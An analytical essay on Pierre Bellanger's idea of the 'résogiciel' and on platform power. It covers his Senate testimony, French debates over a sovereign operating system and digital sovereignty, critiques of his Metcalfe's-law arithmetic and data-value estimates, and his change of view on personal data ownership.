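# Pierre Bellanger's concept of the "résogiciel" and platform power

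## Who Pierre Bellanger is and what he means by "résogiciel"

*Résogiciel* is a French word for a system that combines network, software and data under one company's control. Pierre Bellanger, the founder and head of the Paris radio station Skyrock, coined the word from *réseau* (network) and *logiciel* (software). It covers companies such as Google and Facebook. He argues that a company with such a system can enter industries new to it, from insurance to transport, because it knows the customers better than the established firms do. He concludes that a country that depends on foreign networks and software loses much of its power to apply its own laws. When the French Senate opened an inquiry into digital sovereignty in May 2019, he was its first witness.

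### A broadcaster on the network

Bellanger, born in 1958, was a biology student in Paris when he joined the free-radio movement of the late 1970s, which helped end the state's monopoly on broadcasting. He launched Skyrock in 1986 and built it into a national station with a young audience. By then he was already running services on the Minitel, the French network of screen terminals that came before the web. In 1993, according to testimony in Longuet's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur la souveraineté numérique* (2019), he proposed that France Télécom, then the state telephone operator, create an internet service company named France en ligne, modelled on an American one. He chose a public operator because he saw the network as a public matter. A joint venture with France Télécom followed in 1994.

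His largest online venture, the free blogging site Skyblog, opened in December 2002 as a side project of the radio station. It became a full social network, Skyrock.com, in 2007, and in June 2008 it ranked seventh in the world, with over 21 million visitors. It closed in August 2023. Bellanger has also sold a secure messaging service, Skred, since 2017. He therefore knows the industry from the inside, but he is hardly neutral, because he competed with the companies he describes, mostly lost, and has a product to offer people who distrust them.

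### The word and its parts

Bellanger developed the idea over about a decade of writing. The title of his 2003 text, "La convergence, c'est le code" ("Convergence is code"), already put software at the centre of the merging of media and networks. He published an essay on digital sovereignty in the review *Le Débat* in 2012, then a book, *La souveraineté numérique*, in 2014. Its back cover carries a warning, which he repeated to the senators five years later, that the internet will do to the middle classes what globalisation did to the working classes.

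The word *résogiciel* was being used in parliament by 16 May 2019. Gérard Longuet, the senator who drafted the inquiry's report, credited Bellanger with coining it and explained it only briefly, as a name for a world in which the power of networks and software is a political fact. Bellanger did not use the word in his replies that day, though nearly everything he described was an example of it.

*Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?* ("How to win a lost war"), Bellanger's article for a French journal of security and justice, comes close to defining the résogiciel. It describes a networked operating system, the base software that runs sensors, machines, infrastructure, servers and terminals together. When linked, such systems form "une intelligence globale reliant le tout" (one overall intelligence connecting everything). He gives Google's Android, the software on most of the world's phones,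 as a first stage. The article also lists seventeen parts of the network, all of which, he complains, are under a sovereignty other than France's: components, processors, sensors, devices, code, programs, online services, mobile applications, operating systems, networks, cables, protocols, encryption methods, servers, algorithms, interfaces and, last, "transactional platforms".

That placement shows what "résogiciel" adds to "platform", the more usual term for a digital service that people and firms must go through to reach each other. In *Puissance des plateformes numériques, territoires et souverainetés*, the sociologist Dominique Boullier (2022) defines a platform as a marketplace that brings supply and demand together, profits from everyone's work and takes a cut from most of the people doing it. By this definition IBM, despite its size, is not a platform, because it has not organised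 such a marketplace around itself. Boullier defines a platform by its position between two groups, while Bellanger is at least as interested in who owns the underlying phone software, servers and encryption.

Uber shows the difference. It is a platform in Boullier's sense, since drivers and passengers meet through it, but it reaches both through phones whose operating systems belong to Apple and Google, and it could not survive long if those two shut it out. Google has both the marketplace and the layers below it. Facebook fits the term "résogiciel" less well than Google does, because it does not control its own stack. In 2021 Apple changed the iPhone's software so that apps had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' services, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, estimated the cost to its 2022 sales at about $10 billion.

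So the term is best understood as a matter of degree. Boullier likewise separates Amazon, Google and Facebook from Apple and Microsoft, which have other businesses that sometimes earn more than their platforms do. An information report by the French National Assembly notes that the five companies rely on personal data to varying extents. Bellanger's account of how a résogiciel takes over a sector gives data a large role, so it describes some of these companies better than others.

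### How a résogiciel takes over a sector

The process starts with information that people hand over while doing something else. Bellanger's examples before the Senate were address books, appointments, till receipts and connected loudspeakers with microphones. A shop or a bank sees its own dealings with a customer, while the company that runs the phone, the mail and the search engine sees traces of many such dealings at once. He compared France to a football team on a pitch that slopes towards its own goal, because French firms cannot collect nearly as much data.

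With these data the newcomer can estimate what people will want, or what they will cost, more accurately than the firms already established in the sector. It turns the estimate into an offer, and because it also runs the screen on which people look for offers, it becomes the usual route to the customer. Grumbach (2015), writing independently of Bellanger, treats this intermediary position as central to the change. In that account, data are the raw material and "algorithmic intermediation", the matching of people and resources by software, is the basic mechanism.

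Once customers arrive by that route, its owner can set the conditions. Bellanger told the senators about a large French bank that had recently tried to update its mobile app. The platform refused the update, and the bank received a message from Dublin saying that its encryption protocol was not accessible. He concluded that banking secrecy no longer existed. That is too much to infer from one refused update, but the story does show a regulated bank asking a foreign company for permission to change its own product. A former vice-president of the *New York Times* described the same relationship to a more recent inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, saying that the newspaper regards the rules of Google or Meta as more important than those of any particular country because they affect it more.

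In the last step, the company that controls access makes money from it. It can charge for access, favour its own service, or leave incumbents to do the costly work at a price it sets. Bellanger describes the outcome with a pun on the French word *social*: the social networks are in California and the "plans sociaux", or redundancy schemes, are in Picardy.

Insurance, one of Bellanger's own examples, illustrates the whole sequence with numbers. He told the Senate that health data make it possible to group people with similar profiles and design a policy for them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 people who cost it an average of €500 a year each, and charges everyone a little over €500. Of these, 800 cost €300 and 200 cost €1,300, but the insurer cannot tell them apart. A company with years of data on their purchases, movements and searches can, at least roughly. It offers the 800 a policy at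 €400, they accept, and it earns €100 on each. The old insurer is left with 200 customers who cost €1,300 and pay about €500, so it must either raise its price until they leave too or ask the data company for customers. If it asks for customers, it still carries the risk and handles the claims, while the data company decides which customers it gets and how much it pays for them.

Economists call the middle of this story adverse selection, and nobody disputes the arithmetic, but whether companies can do this in practice is an open question. Senator Sylvie Robert objected at the hearing that the European data protection regulation, the GDPR, already protects people. Bellanger answered that a person's till receipts can now predict colon cancer, and that receipts, unlike the cancer, are not purely personal. He cited no study for this, and even an accurate prediction would not settle whether an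 insurer may lawfully use it. His legal point is stronger than his medical one, because rules written for medical files may not cover a prediction based on grocery purchases.

Google's record in insurance is evidence against Bellanger's argument. It opened a car-insurance comparison service in Britain in 2012 and in the United States in 2015. It closed both in 2016, even though it had the data, the search engine and access to customers. Insurers kept the licences, the capital, the claims staff and the willingness to bear losses. Platforms seem to capture an industry faster when the incumbents' main asset is access to customers, as in classified advertising or hotel booking, than when the incumbents do something the platform would rather not do.

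Money is a rival explanation for the cases in which capture succeeds. Bellanger himself told the senators that a large social network had burned through a billion euros before it had a business plan, and invited them to try that with their bank. Boullier treats this as a mechanism in its own right, in which investors fund the crushing of competitors because they expect a monopoly at the end. Uber could undercut taxis without a large store of data, but it needed investors who would accept years of losses. Bellanger treated Uber as a sign of the whole system's strength. He told the Senate that a transport company, evidently Uber, had just listed at $100 billion, which he said was as much as all the transport in the world. Uber had listed six days earlier at about $82 billion, and a single American railway, Union Pacific, was worth more than that.

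### The cost of not knowing

The sequence rests on a general argument about why data are worth so much. Bellanger told the Senate that organisations protect themselves against uncertainty either by pooling risks, as insurers do, or by waste. A newspaper publisher who does not know where readers will buy supplies every kiosk and takes back 40% of the copies unsold. Half of all food is lost between the farm and the plate, and 20% of water leaks from the pipes. In total, he said, protection against uncertainty consumes 10 to 15% of the value of firms and administrations, and data can now replace the waste with certainty. He then valued the data themselves at 10 to 15% of gross national product, which for France in 2019 comes to roughly €240 to €360 billion a year.

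He gave no source or calculation for the figure. It cannot be derived from his three examples, because they are shares of copies, food and water rather than of value, and he picked those three trades because they waste a great deal. The losses also don't all have the same cause. Pipes leak mainly because they are old, and although sensors can find a leak sooner, workers still have to dig up the road to repair it.

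The newspaper is his best case, but even there the saving is smaller than it looks. A publisher who prints 100 copies and sells 60 could, with perfect foresight, print only 60. If printing and delivery make up half the costs, that saves 40% of one half, or 20% of the total, because the journalists cost the same as before. Real forecasts are imperfect, and a publisher who prints exactly the expected number will run out at many kiosks, so it makes sense to print some extra copies to avoid losing sales.

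Pooling raises a different difficulty, because most of what people pay into an insurance pool comes back to them or to other members as claims. Only the cost of running the pool is value lost to uncertainty. When better data let a company identify the customers who cost least to insure, as in the example of the 1,000 insured, money changes hands but the total cost of illness stays the same. Bellanger's figure adds together waste that data might remove and margins that data might transfer. The margins matter more for his argument about capture, because a résogiciel can profit from a sector without making it less wasteful.

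The estimate also wrongly treats what organisations spend on uncertainty as what data can save them, and it assumes without support that a share of the value of firms and administrations is the same share of national product. The direction of the argument is sound, because firms do pay to guard against what they cannot foresee and better forecasts do reduce those costs, but the 10 to 15% is best treated as his guess.

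### Network effects and Metcalfe's law

Bellanger uses data to explain why a résogiciel can enter a sector, and the network effect to explain why nobody then dislodges it. The network effect is the gain in a service's value to its users as more people or machines join it. He presented it to the Senate as one of several forces that multiply each other. He said that machines become a million times more powerful every twenty years and that software advances 43 times as much, for a combined gain of 43,000 billion times.

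The multiplication works if software improves 43 million times while hardware improves one million times. The number 43 probably comes from a well-known example in a 2010 report to the American president by his science advisers. Over fifteen years, the time needed to solve one production-planning problem fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Bellanger turned this result for one kind of problem into a law for software in general.

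Bellanger's network arithmetic has a more obvious fault. He said that the value of a machine is proportional to the square of the number of machines it connects to. By this rule, each machine is worth 10², or 100, in a network of ten and 11², or 121, in a network of eleven. Increasing the size of the network by 10% therefore raises the value of every machine by 21%.

Bellanger was using Metcalfe's law, named after Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers. The law usually gives the value of the whole network, not of each machine. Each of *n* members can reach roughly *n* others, so there are roughly *n* × *n* possible connections. Bellanger's figures of 100 for ten machines and 121 for eleven are therefore totals. Divided by the number of machines, they give a value per machine of 10 and then 11, a rise of 10%, which is the same rate as the number of machines.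 If each machine were worth *n*², the whole network would be worth *n*³, and its value would rise from 1,000 to 1,331.

In *Comment gagner une guerre perdue ?*, Bellanger overstates the effect in another way. He writes that size multiplies power exponentially, and concludes that in the end there is only one network, the largest. But under Metcalfe's law, value grows with the square of membership, so a network that doubles its membership becomes four times as valuable. If growth were exponential, the network's value could double with every new member.

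How far ahead the leader is depends on which rule is used. In "Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong", published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2006, Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected mainly that the law counts every connection as equally valuable, when most people never use most of the connections open to them. They proposed ranking each member's contacts by importance and valuing the first at 1, the second at 1/2, the third at 1/3 and so on. The sum of that series grows like the logarithm of *n*, so each member's benefit is about log *n* and the whole network's value is about *n* log *n*. The table shows what one new member adds under each rule, with natural logarithms in the last row.

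| Rule | Value of the whole network | One member joins 10 | One member joins 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellanger's Senate version | *n*³ | 331 | 3,003,001 | about 9,070 |
| Metcalfe's law | *n*² | 21 | 2,001 | about 95 |
| Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly | *n* log *n* | 3.4 | 7.9 | about 2.4 |

Under Metcalfe's law, a small rival has almost no chance, because a new member adds 95 times as much value to the network of 1,000 as to the rival. Under *n* log *n*, the large network's advantage is a factor of 2.4, which a rival might overcome with a better product or a lower price.

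Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly also argued from how internet carriers behave. Under the square rule, connecting two networks of sizes *m* and *n* raises their joint value by 2*mn*, and each side's members gain *mn*, however unequal the two networks are. Large networks should then have as much reason to connect as small ones. In practice, big carriers have often refused to exchange traffic with small ones unless the small ones pay, which makes sense if the small side gains more, as it does under the logarithmic rule.

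Later tests on company accounts supported Metcalfe. In 2013, he found in the journal *Computer* that Facebook's revenue over its first decade fitted the square of its user numbers well. In 2015, Xing-Zhou Zhang, Jing-Jie Liu and Zhi-Wei Xu compared several rules using figures from Facebook and Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, and the square again fitted best. Both tests use revenue to measure value. Revenue is a doubtful measure of what users get from a network, but a fair measure of what the owner can take, which is what Bellanger cares about. A more serious problem is that both companies also learned to sell advertising better, and to sell it on phones, while their membership grew. Revenue per user would have risen anyway, but a curve fitted to total revenue attributes that rise to the size of the network.

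The tests also draw on two larger networks. In June 2008, when Skyrock.com had 21 million visitors, comScore counted about 132 million for Facebook and about 118 million for MySpace. Under the square rule, Facebook was then worth 6.3 times as much to each user as Skyrock.com, compared with about 11% more under the logarithmic rule. A French teenager whose friends all kept Skyblogs had little use for the extra hundred million people on Facebook, and Skyrock.com kept its position for some years. MySpace, which had been the largest social network and was still nearly level with Facebook that summer, collapsed within three years. News Corporation had bought it as part of a $580 million deal in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011.

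## The case for digital sovereignty and a French operating system

Bellanger's political argument starts from the observation that competition can bring down a platform without putting its successor under French law. When MySpace collapsed, most of its users went to Facebook, another Californian company, so a French teenager who made the move still depended on terms of use written in California.

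### From liberty to sovereignty

The argument he gave Longuet and the other senators in 2019 has six steps:

1. People are free where the law guarantees their freedom.
2. The law holds where there is public order, meaning that somebody can enforce it.
3. Public order depends on sovereignty.
4. Sovereignty needs a population, a territory with borders and a common rule.
5. The network has none of these. Terms of use and American courts take their place.
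6. France must therefore create them on the network, or its citizens' freedom there has no guarantee.

The first two steps are familiar political theory. They imply that sovereignty is necessary but not sufficient for freedom. Bellanger accepts this, and gave the senators the example of North Korea, which is sovereign but not free.

The third step needs more support, because a state can keep order without controlling everything itself. Claire Landais, who ran the French government's secretariat for defence and national security, testified a week after Bellanger and treated sovereignty as a set of powers that a state can keep or delegate individually. Her first example was proof of identity, which only states used to certify, though many websites now accept a Facebook login. France did not ban such logins, but under a 2016 law a digital identity counts as reliable only if it meets a specification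 from ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Landais saw the task as choosing which powers France cannot give up, whereas Bellanger's chain seems to imply that losing one link means losing everything.

Bellanger overstates the fifth step. He said that if a platform removes a French company's app, the case goes to a court in Sacramento, and that terms of use matter more than the nation's laws. But in February 2016 the Paris court of appeal had already refused to let Facebook send a French user's complaint to California, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million four months before he spoke. Businesses have less protection than consumers against such contracts, though in 2022 the Paris commercial court fined Google €2 million, about four minutes of its parent company's revenue, for the terms it imposed on app developers.

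Bellanger gave a better example from the summer of 2016, when, he said, a list of several dozen French people to be killed circulated on an encrypted messaging service. He said the state tried to have the list removed and the service banned, but the platforms refused to withdraw the app. The service was probably Telegram, which jihadists were then using to call for attacks in France. In August 2024 French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, when he landed near Paris. A month later the company announced that it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses in response to valid legal requests. France could put pressure on the company, but only once Durov was on French soil, eight years after the list circulated.

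The former *New York Times* vice-president who testified to the Assemblée nationale offered a more defensible version of the fifth step. He argued that any infrastructure governs the people who use it, and that democratic states normally neutralise that power through their own decisions but have not done so for digital systems. His argument holds even if the network is subject to law, because a company can refuse an update or close an account immediately, while a court may take years to decide whether it was entitled to.

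### Why he started with the operating system

In *La souveraineté numérique* (2014), Bellanger proposed a state digital commission that would develop a sovereign operating system. An operating system determines which programs a device will run, what data each program can read and whose updates the device accepts. A state that controls it can therefore prevent violations of its rules rather than only punish them afterwards. Bellanger told the senators, for instance, that no app should be able to ask for a user's address book without express authorisation, and an operating system could enforce this by withholding the address book.

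Members of parliament took up the plan in this form. In *Amendement no CL116*, Martin-Lalande, Daubresse and colleagues (2016) called the operating system the key to sovereignty because it runs every connected machine. They credited Bellanger with demonstrating that a sovereign system would give the state back control over how its laws apply on the network. They wanted it to be open to everyone and eventually shared across Europe. A rival text added encryption protocols, which would control who can read the data. Bellanger's own idea was broader still, extending beyond phones and computers.

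Calling the operating system the key to digital sovereignty overstates what it can do. Bellanger's own list of the network's parts includes processors and components, which lie beneath the operating system, and online services, which run on top of it. A French operating system on an American processor, running American apps, would bring only one layer under French control. That layer is still a good place to start because so much passes through it.

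### The operating system in parliament

Arnaud Montebourg, then minister for the economy and digital affairs, talked about a French operating system in 2014 and based it on Bellanger's "French résogiciel", according to *Un système d'exploitation français pour la souveraineté numérique* (2016), a collective article on the free-software site LinuxFr. In January 2016, the bill for a Digital Republic gave supporters on both left and right a chance to raise the idea in parliament. Batho and Grandguillaume (2016), in *Amendement no CL129*, quoted Bellanger's book and asked for a government report, within three months of the law's enactment, on creating a "Commissariat à la souveraineté numérique" under the prime minister. The report was to explain how the commission would establish a sovereign operating system and encryption protocols.

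They asked only for a report because the Assembly had ruled an earlier proposal inadmissible. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2016) records that Delphine Batho had first proposed letting the government create the commission by decree, but only the government can request such powers. Axelle Lemaire, the minister responsible for the bill, supported the report but thought the operating system would be of little practical use. Anne-Yvonne Le Dain, a deputy, warned against a digital Maginot line, referring to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The committee still adopted the amendment on 13 January, and the opposition withdrew its own version.

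Engineers criticised the proposal more bluntly. In *Un OS souverain, c’est quoi, et ça mène à quoi ?*, Bortzmeyer (2016) pointed out that the deputies had not defined "operating system". If they meant a complete set of software that ordinary people could work with, only a company the size of Microsoft or the worldwide community of free-software developers could write it. If they meant a modified version of an existing free system, France already had one. ANSSI had been developing CLIP, a secure Linux-based system, since 2005 for organisations whose failure would endanger the country.

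Bortzmeyer's main objection was political. He listed what a sovereign system might do, including keeping personal data from Google, offering strong encryption and giving the state hidden access. Strong encryption and hidden access are incompatible, and the deputies had not chosen between them. A citizen who wants privacy and a government that wants to read messages can both call their aim sovereignty. ANSSI's director general, himself a state official, raised the same problem. According to the LinuxFr article, he called the project nonsense and rejected the idea of a system full of "saletés" (dirty tricks) for the intelligence services.

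When Longuet teased Bellanger in 2019 for trusting the state despite being a free-radio pioneer, Bellanger replied that he preferred to be under the control of a state in which he could vote. That is a reason to prefer French control to American control, but it does not settle whether the state should have a way into people's phones.

Cost was a smaller obstacle than it looks. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, a witness cited a university study that estimated the cost of an operating system at about €800 million, or €12 per French person, and judged it uneconomic. The witness disagreed, because companies spend €2,000 to €5,000 a year on computing for each workstation, and a single ransomware attack had cost the manufacturer Saint-Gobain €250 million. The network effect was a harder problem. People buy phones that run the apps they want, and developers write apps for the phones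 people have. Microsoft had written off $7.6 billion on its phone business in 2015, even though Windows already ran on most of the world's desktop computers. A month before the French vote, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that it would stop selling phones with its own free operating system.

The request for a report was article 16 ter of the bill as the Assembly passed it, and became article 29 of the law of 7 October 2016, which made the report due in early January 2017. Bortzmeyer had sketched five possible outcomes, from a quickly forgotten vote to a compulsory system with built-in surveillance, and the first was closest to what happened. When Franck Montaugé, the chairman of the Senate inquiry, introduced Bellanger in May 2019, he noted that neither the commission nor the operating system had been created.

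### Empires and cut-offs

By then Bellanger's proposal was more modest. He told the senators that France would go on using American and Chinese phones but would ask the manufacturers to build French rules into their operating systems. He compared this to the way a toy made in China and sold by an American shop still has to carry a European label.

He placed the proposal in a world of "cyber-empires", powers that control their own data, software, protocols, encryption, servers and processors. He said the United States has three operating systems that are used everywhere, including in the hearing room, and that all three are subject to American courts. In his account, China has built its own empire behind a barrier, and Europe is a vassal. He rejected the Chinese model because it does not suit a democracy and because, he said, a closed network always loses to an open one. The second reason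 is doubtful. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance grew up behind China's barrier, and ByteDance's TikTok then took users from American companies in their own market. Longuet made the more practical objection that a country needs something like 1.3 billion people to stay outside the system.

Bellanger wanted an "open sovereignty" instead, in which France sets its own rules and then makes agreements with Germany or Spain. He argued that a country's size does not matter, because South Korea and Israel are sovereign. South Korea has its own leading search engine and messaging service, but Samsung, its largest phone maker, uses Google's Android. The country has kept some layers and given up others, much as Landais described. Bellanger was also too confident that foreign companies had accepted local rules in every country that asked. Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to a Chinese operator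 in 2018, but LinkedIn would not store Russian users' data in Russia, and the Russian authorities blocked it in 2016.

Two events later in 2019 gave Bellanger stronger evidence. The American government restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, on national security grounds, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. In October, Adobe announced that it would close every account in Venezuela to comply with American sanctions, so designers there were about to lose Photoshop over a dispute between two governments. Adobe kept the accounts open after obtaining a licence from the US Treasury later that month, but Venezuelans' access had depended on the American government throughout.

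Huawei also offers the closest thing to a test of the sovereign operating system. It launched its own, HarmonyOS, within three months, and by early 2024 the system had overtaken Apple's in China. Yet Huawei's phone sales fell from about 240 million in 2019 to around 35 million in 2021, largely because further American rules cut off its supply of advanced chips. Having its own operating system did not protect Huawei from restrictions on hardware. Huawei also had two advantages that a French system in 2016 would have lacked, a vast home market and customers who could no longer get the alternative on its phones.

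Bellanger warned in 2019 that a "national cloud" running on American suppliers' servers would remain within reach of American law. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France testified to another Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent, though he said this had never happened. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

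### The East India Company and antitrust law

Longuet reminded Bellanger that American antitrust law had broken up Standard Oil and the telephone company AT&T, and asked whether the same could happen to the platforms. Bellanger did not think so, and compared them to the East India Companies. In his comparison, the network is the sea, which the English claimed to keep free because they controlled it. The East India Companies had their own armed forces and powers delegated by the state, which occasionally called them to order. Today's platforms have an "organic" link with their governments, he said, and Europe is in India's position. When Senator Rachel Mazuir objected that Donald Trump himself complained that these companies did as they pleased, Bellanger replied that there was no conductor, only musicians who got on well.

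The history does not quite support his prediction, because a government can dismantle a company that has served it well. The British Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and stopped it trading twenty years later, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. The comparison is still useful because India remained under British rule after that. Similarly, if an American court split Google in two, France would continue to depend on American companies.

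Bernard Benhamou, who also testified to the inquiry, saw a different obstacle. In an interview with Dardayrol and Mantienne (2019) in *Concurrence et numérique*, he said that regulators can no longer use price as a guide when services are mostly free. American courts have since addressed this problem by looking at advertisers, who do pay. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and found that Google could raise the price of search advertisements without losing business to rivals.

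Bellanger's prediction about the remedy has held so far. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, and both sides appealed early in 2026. But his reasons differed from Bellanger's. He thought the government had asked for more than the offence justified, and that AI chatbots were already bringing new competition. The government had fought for the sale, which counts against the idea of musicians who get on well. In a second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

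The European Union has meanwhile done something close to what Bellanger wanted. Its Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, imposes obligations on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, rather than breaking them up. They must, for example, let users install rival app stores and not favour their own services. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple which functions of the iPhone's operating system it must open to other makers' watches and headphones, and in January 2026 it began similar proceedings over Android. These are public rules built into foreign operating systems, as Bellanger had proposed. Yet they came from an institution that, he told the senators, makes law and administers but has very little to do with sovereignty.

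The companies and the American government have both resisted the EU's digital rules. Apple has withheld some iPhone features from European users, blaming the Digital Markets Act. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act in April 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December the American government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States. Bellanger's "organic link" describes this defense of American platforms abroad much better than it describes the same government's legal action against Google at home.

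### French policy in 2026

French politicians now use Bellanger's vocabulary, and "digital sovereignty" is part of the economy minister's title. In July 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026) presented the findings of a National Assembly inquiry into digital dependence. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, the inquiry described France as "vassalisée". In her own short summary, Chatelain wrote that companies dominant in one layer of the internet were spreading across all the others, which is close to what Bellanger means by a résogiciel. The resemblance is not evidence that he influenced her, because the concentration was obvious by 2026. A witness at one hearing of the Assemblée nationale said Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 72% of the European cloud market. Bellanger's influence is documented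 for Montebourg's 2014 plan and the 2016 amendments.

France still has no digital commission of the kind Bellanger proposed, which would build software. The nearest new body is an observatory of digital sovereignty, whose task is to measure what the country depends on, according to the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Lancement de l’Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique* (2026). The government has also changed its definition of sovereignty. A circular on public purchasing of 5 February 2026, which a witness quoted to the Assemblée nationale (2026), defines it as a nation's capacity to act autonomously in its strategic fields while keeping its technological dependencies under control. This definition allows foreign suppliers, provided the state knows which ones it could do without.

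France also has no sovereign operating system for the public, though free software has spread inside the state. Bellanger praised the gendarmerie, the military police force, for building its tools on free software. Chatelain's inquiry also cited it as an example, since fewer than 2% of its workstations still have Microsoft Office. A witness from one ministry told the Assemblée nationale that all the ministry's information systems now run on Linux, mainly Red Hat's version, and that the ministry hoped to give up an IBM database in the medium term. IBM has owned Red Hat since 2019, so giving up the database would not by itself end the ministry's reliance on IBM. The ministry could still leave Red Hat more easily than it could leave Windows, because anyone may copy and modify Linux.

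Policy has moved furthest in Bellanger's direction on tax. He wanted France to tax companies where they collect data. *Amendement no CL122* (Batho and Grandguillaume, 2016) had proposed that anyone processing French citizens' data be tax resident in France, but the committee rejected it. Since 2019 France has instead levied 3% on large platforms' French revenue from targeted advertising and online marketplaces, under a bill that the government introduced before Bellanger testified. Chatelain's inquiry found, in its report to the Assemblée nationale, that corporation tax brought in very little from the big platforms and that non-European companies would contribute hardly anything without this levy. However, the levy applies to revenue and leaves the companies in control of the data.

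## Who should own the data: his change of mind between 2014 and 2019

In January 2014, Bellanger wanted people to own their personal data. His book *La souveraineté numérique* treated ownership as the best way for individuals to control what companies know about them. Four years later, he said he had been wrong in a debate with Gaspard Koenig, a philosopher whose liberal think tank, GénérationLibre, had just made a similar proposal. *Données personnelles* (Bellanger and Koenig, 2018) sets out the debate, which took place at the Institut Diderot shortly after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

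Bellanger had changed his mind well before that. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, heard him on 6 May 2014 for a study of digital technology and fundamental rights. The study, available on the official site Vie publique, still lists his book among works favouring individual ownership. By 18 December he was arguing the opposite to a parliamentary commission. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde sur les « données personnelles et les activités économiques »* (2014), he said he was drawing on his contribution to that study. He therefore gave up the book's position within a year of publishing it, and perhaps within a few months.

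### Marbles and wool

His new argument starts with the address book. Someone who lets an app read it hands over the names and numbers of friends who have not agreed to this. A diary likewise records other people's appointments. Bellanger concluded that data are like a ball of wool, which unwinds when someone pulls one end, rather than a bag of marbles, which can be removed one at a time. If people owned their data, they would be free to sell it, and anyone who sold an address book would be giving away other people's rights too.

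One of Koenig's own examples supports this. He cited the Cambridge Analytica affair to show that people accept contracts they cannot understand. But a clearer contract would have helped only the 300,000 or so people who had installed the quiz app at the centre of the affair. Facebook estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million people, mostly friends of those users.

Bellanger goes too far when he says that personal data hardly exist any more. He reaches that conclusion by defining them as information exclusively about their source. The GDPR's definition is broader and covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. Existing law can therefore give two people rights over the same information, although they cannot each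 be its sole owner.

In Bellanger's supermarket example, the data harms someone who doesn't appear in it, whereas an address book names the people it affects. Volunteers give researchers their own till receipts, with full consent, and the researchers find that a certain pattern of shopping is associated with a higher risk of colon cancer. An insurer then charges a shopper more because her purchases fit the pattern, even though she took part in no study.

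In 2023 a team at Imperial College London did something similar for ovarian cancer, comparing the loyalty-card records of 153 women who had had the disease with those of 120 who had not. The women with cancer had bought more painkillers and indigestion remedies from about eight months before diagnosis. These purchases are far from enough to predict cancer accurately in any one shopper, but they show how volunteers' data can reveal a pattern that applies to other people.

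Bellanger's example leaves out that the insurer also needs the shopper's own receipts, which she could refuse to hand over if she owned them. But in the earlier example of the 1,000 insured people, once the 800 cheaper customers show their receipts to get a price near €300, the insurer can assume that anyone who refuses is one of the 200 who cost €1,300. A healthy woman who refuses only because she wants privacy would then pay about €1,000 a year more. The Conseil d'État gave a similar example in its study: a job applicant who volunteers genetic data puts pressure on the other candidates to do the same.

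A rule about how data is used can solve this problem, though ownership doesn't. French law forbids insurers that cover death or disability from considering genetic test results, even when customers offer them. This protects people who refuse to be tested, and the law doesn't have to settle who owns a genome.

Bellanger's genetic example could be stronger. He said that anyone who reveals a genome reveals 99% of everybody else's, but the part that all humans share identifies nobody. The small part that differs between people exposes relatives. In April 2018, Californian police arrested Joseph DeAngelo for a series of murders after finding distant cousins of his through a genealogy database.

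### A single owner

Bellanger also thought that a market in data would end in monopoly. He applied Metcalfe's law to data and argued that each additional record is worth more to a company that already has many. The largest company can therefore always outbid the others, until a single "propriétaire terminal" (final owner) holds everything.

This assumes that people can sell their data only once. Data can be copied, so a shopper could license the same receipts to ten companies, including small ones. A large buyer might pay extra for exclusive rights, but the law could forbid such contracts. An extra record also isn't always worth more to the company that already has the most data. A random sample of 1,000 people measures the share who buy a product to within about three percentage points. Adding 3,000 people halves that error, but adding them to a sample of a million changes almost nothing.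 Bellanger's reasoning works better when a company combines different kinds of data about the same person, such as purchases, movements and searches.

He had also told the Assemblée nationale in 2014 that data monopolies were already forming. French law gave nobody ownership of their personal data at the time, so something other than a property right must have produced these monopolies. Koenig believed ownership would break them up because people could withdraw their data, but he offered no evidence that enough people would.

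### Koenig's case for property

Koenig sees property as a means of emancipation. He pointed out that authors gained copyright when printing spread, and argued that people now need a similar right against the internet companies. Those companies own their databases, while the people who supply the data get a free service on terms they cannot negotiate. Under his plan, someone could give medical data to researchers, sell shopping data, and keep location data private by paying for the navigation app Waze. GenerationLibre (2018) considered two legal forms for this right, intellectual property and a licence. It also proposed treating the exchange of services for data as barter and charging VAT on it.

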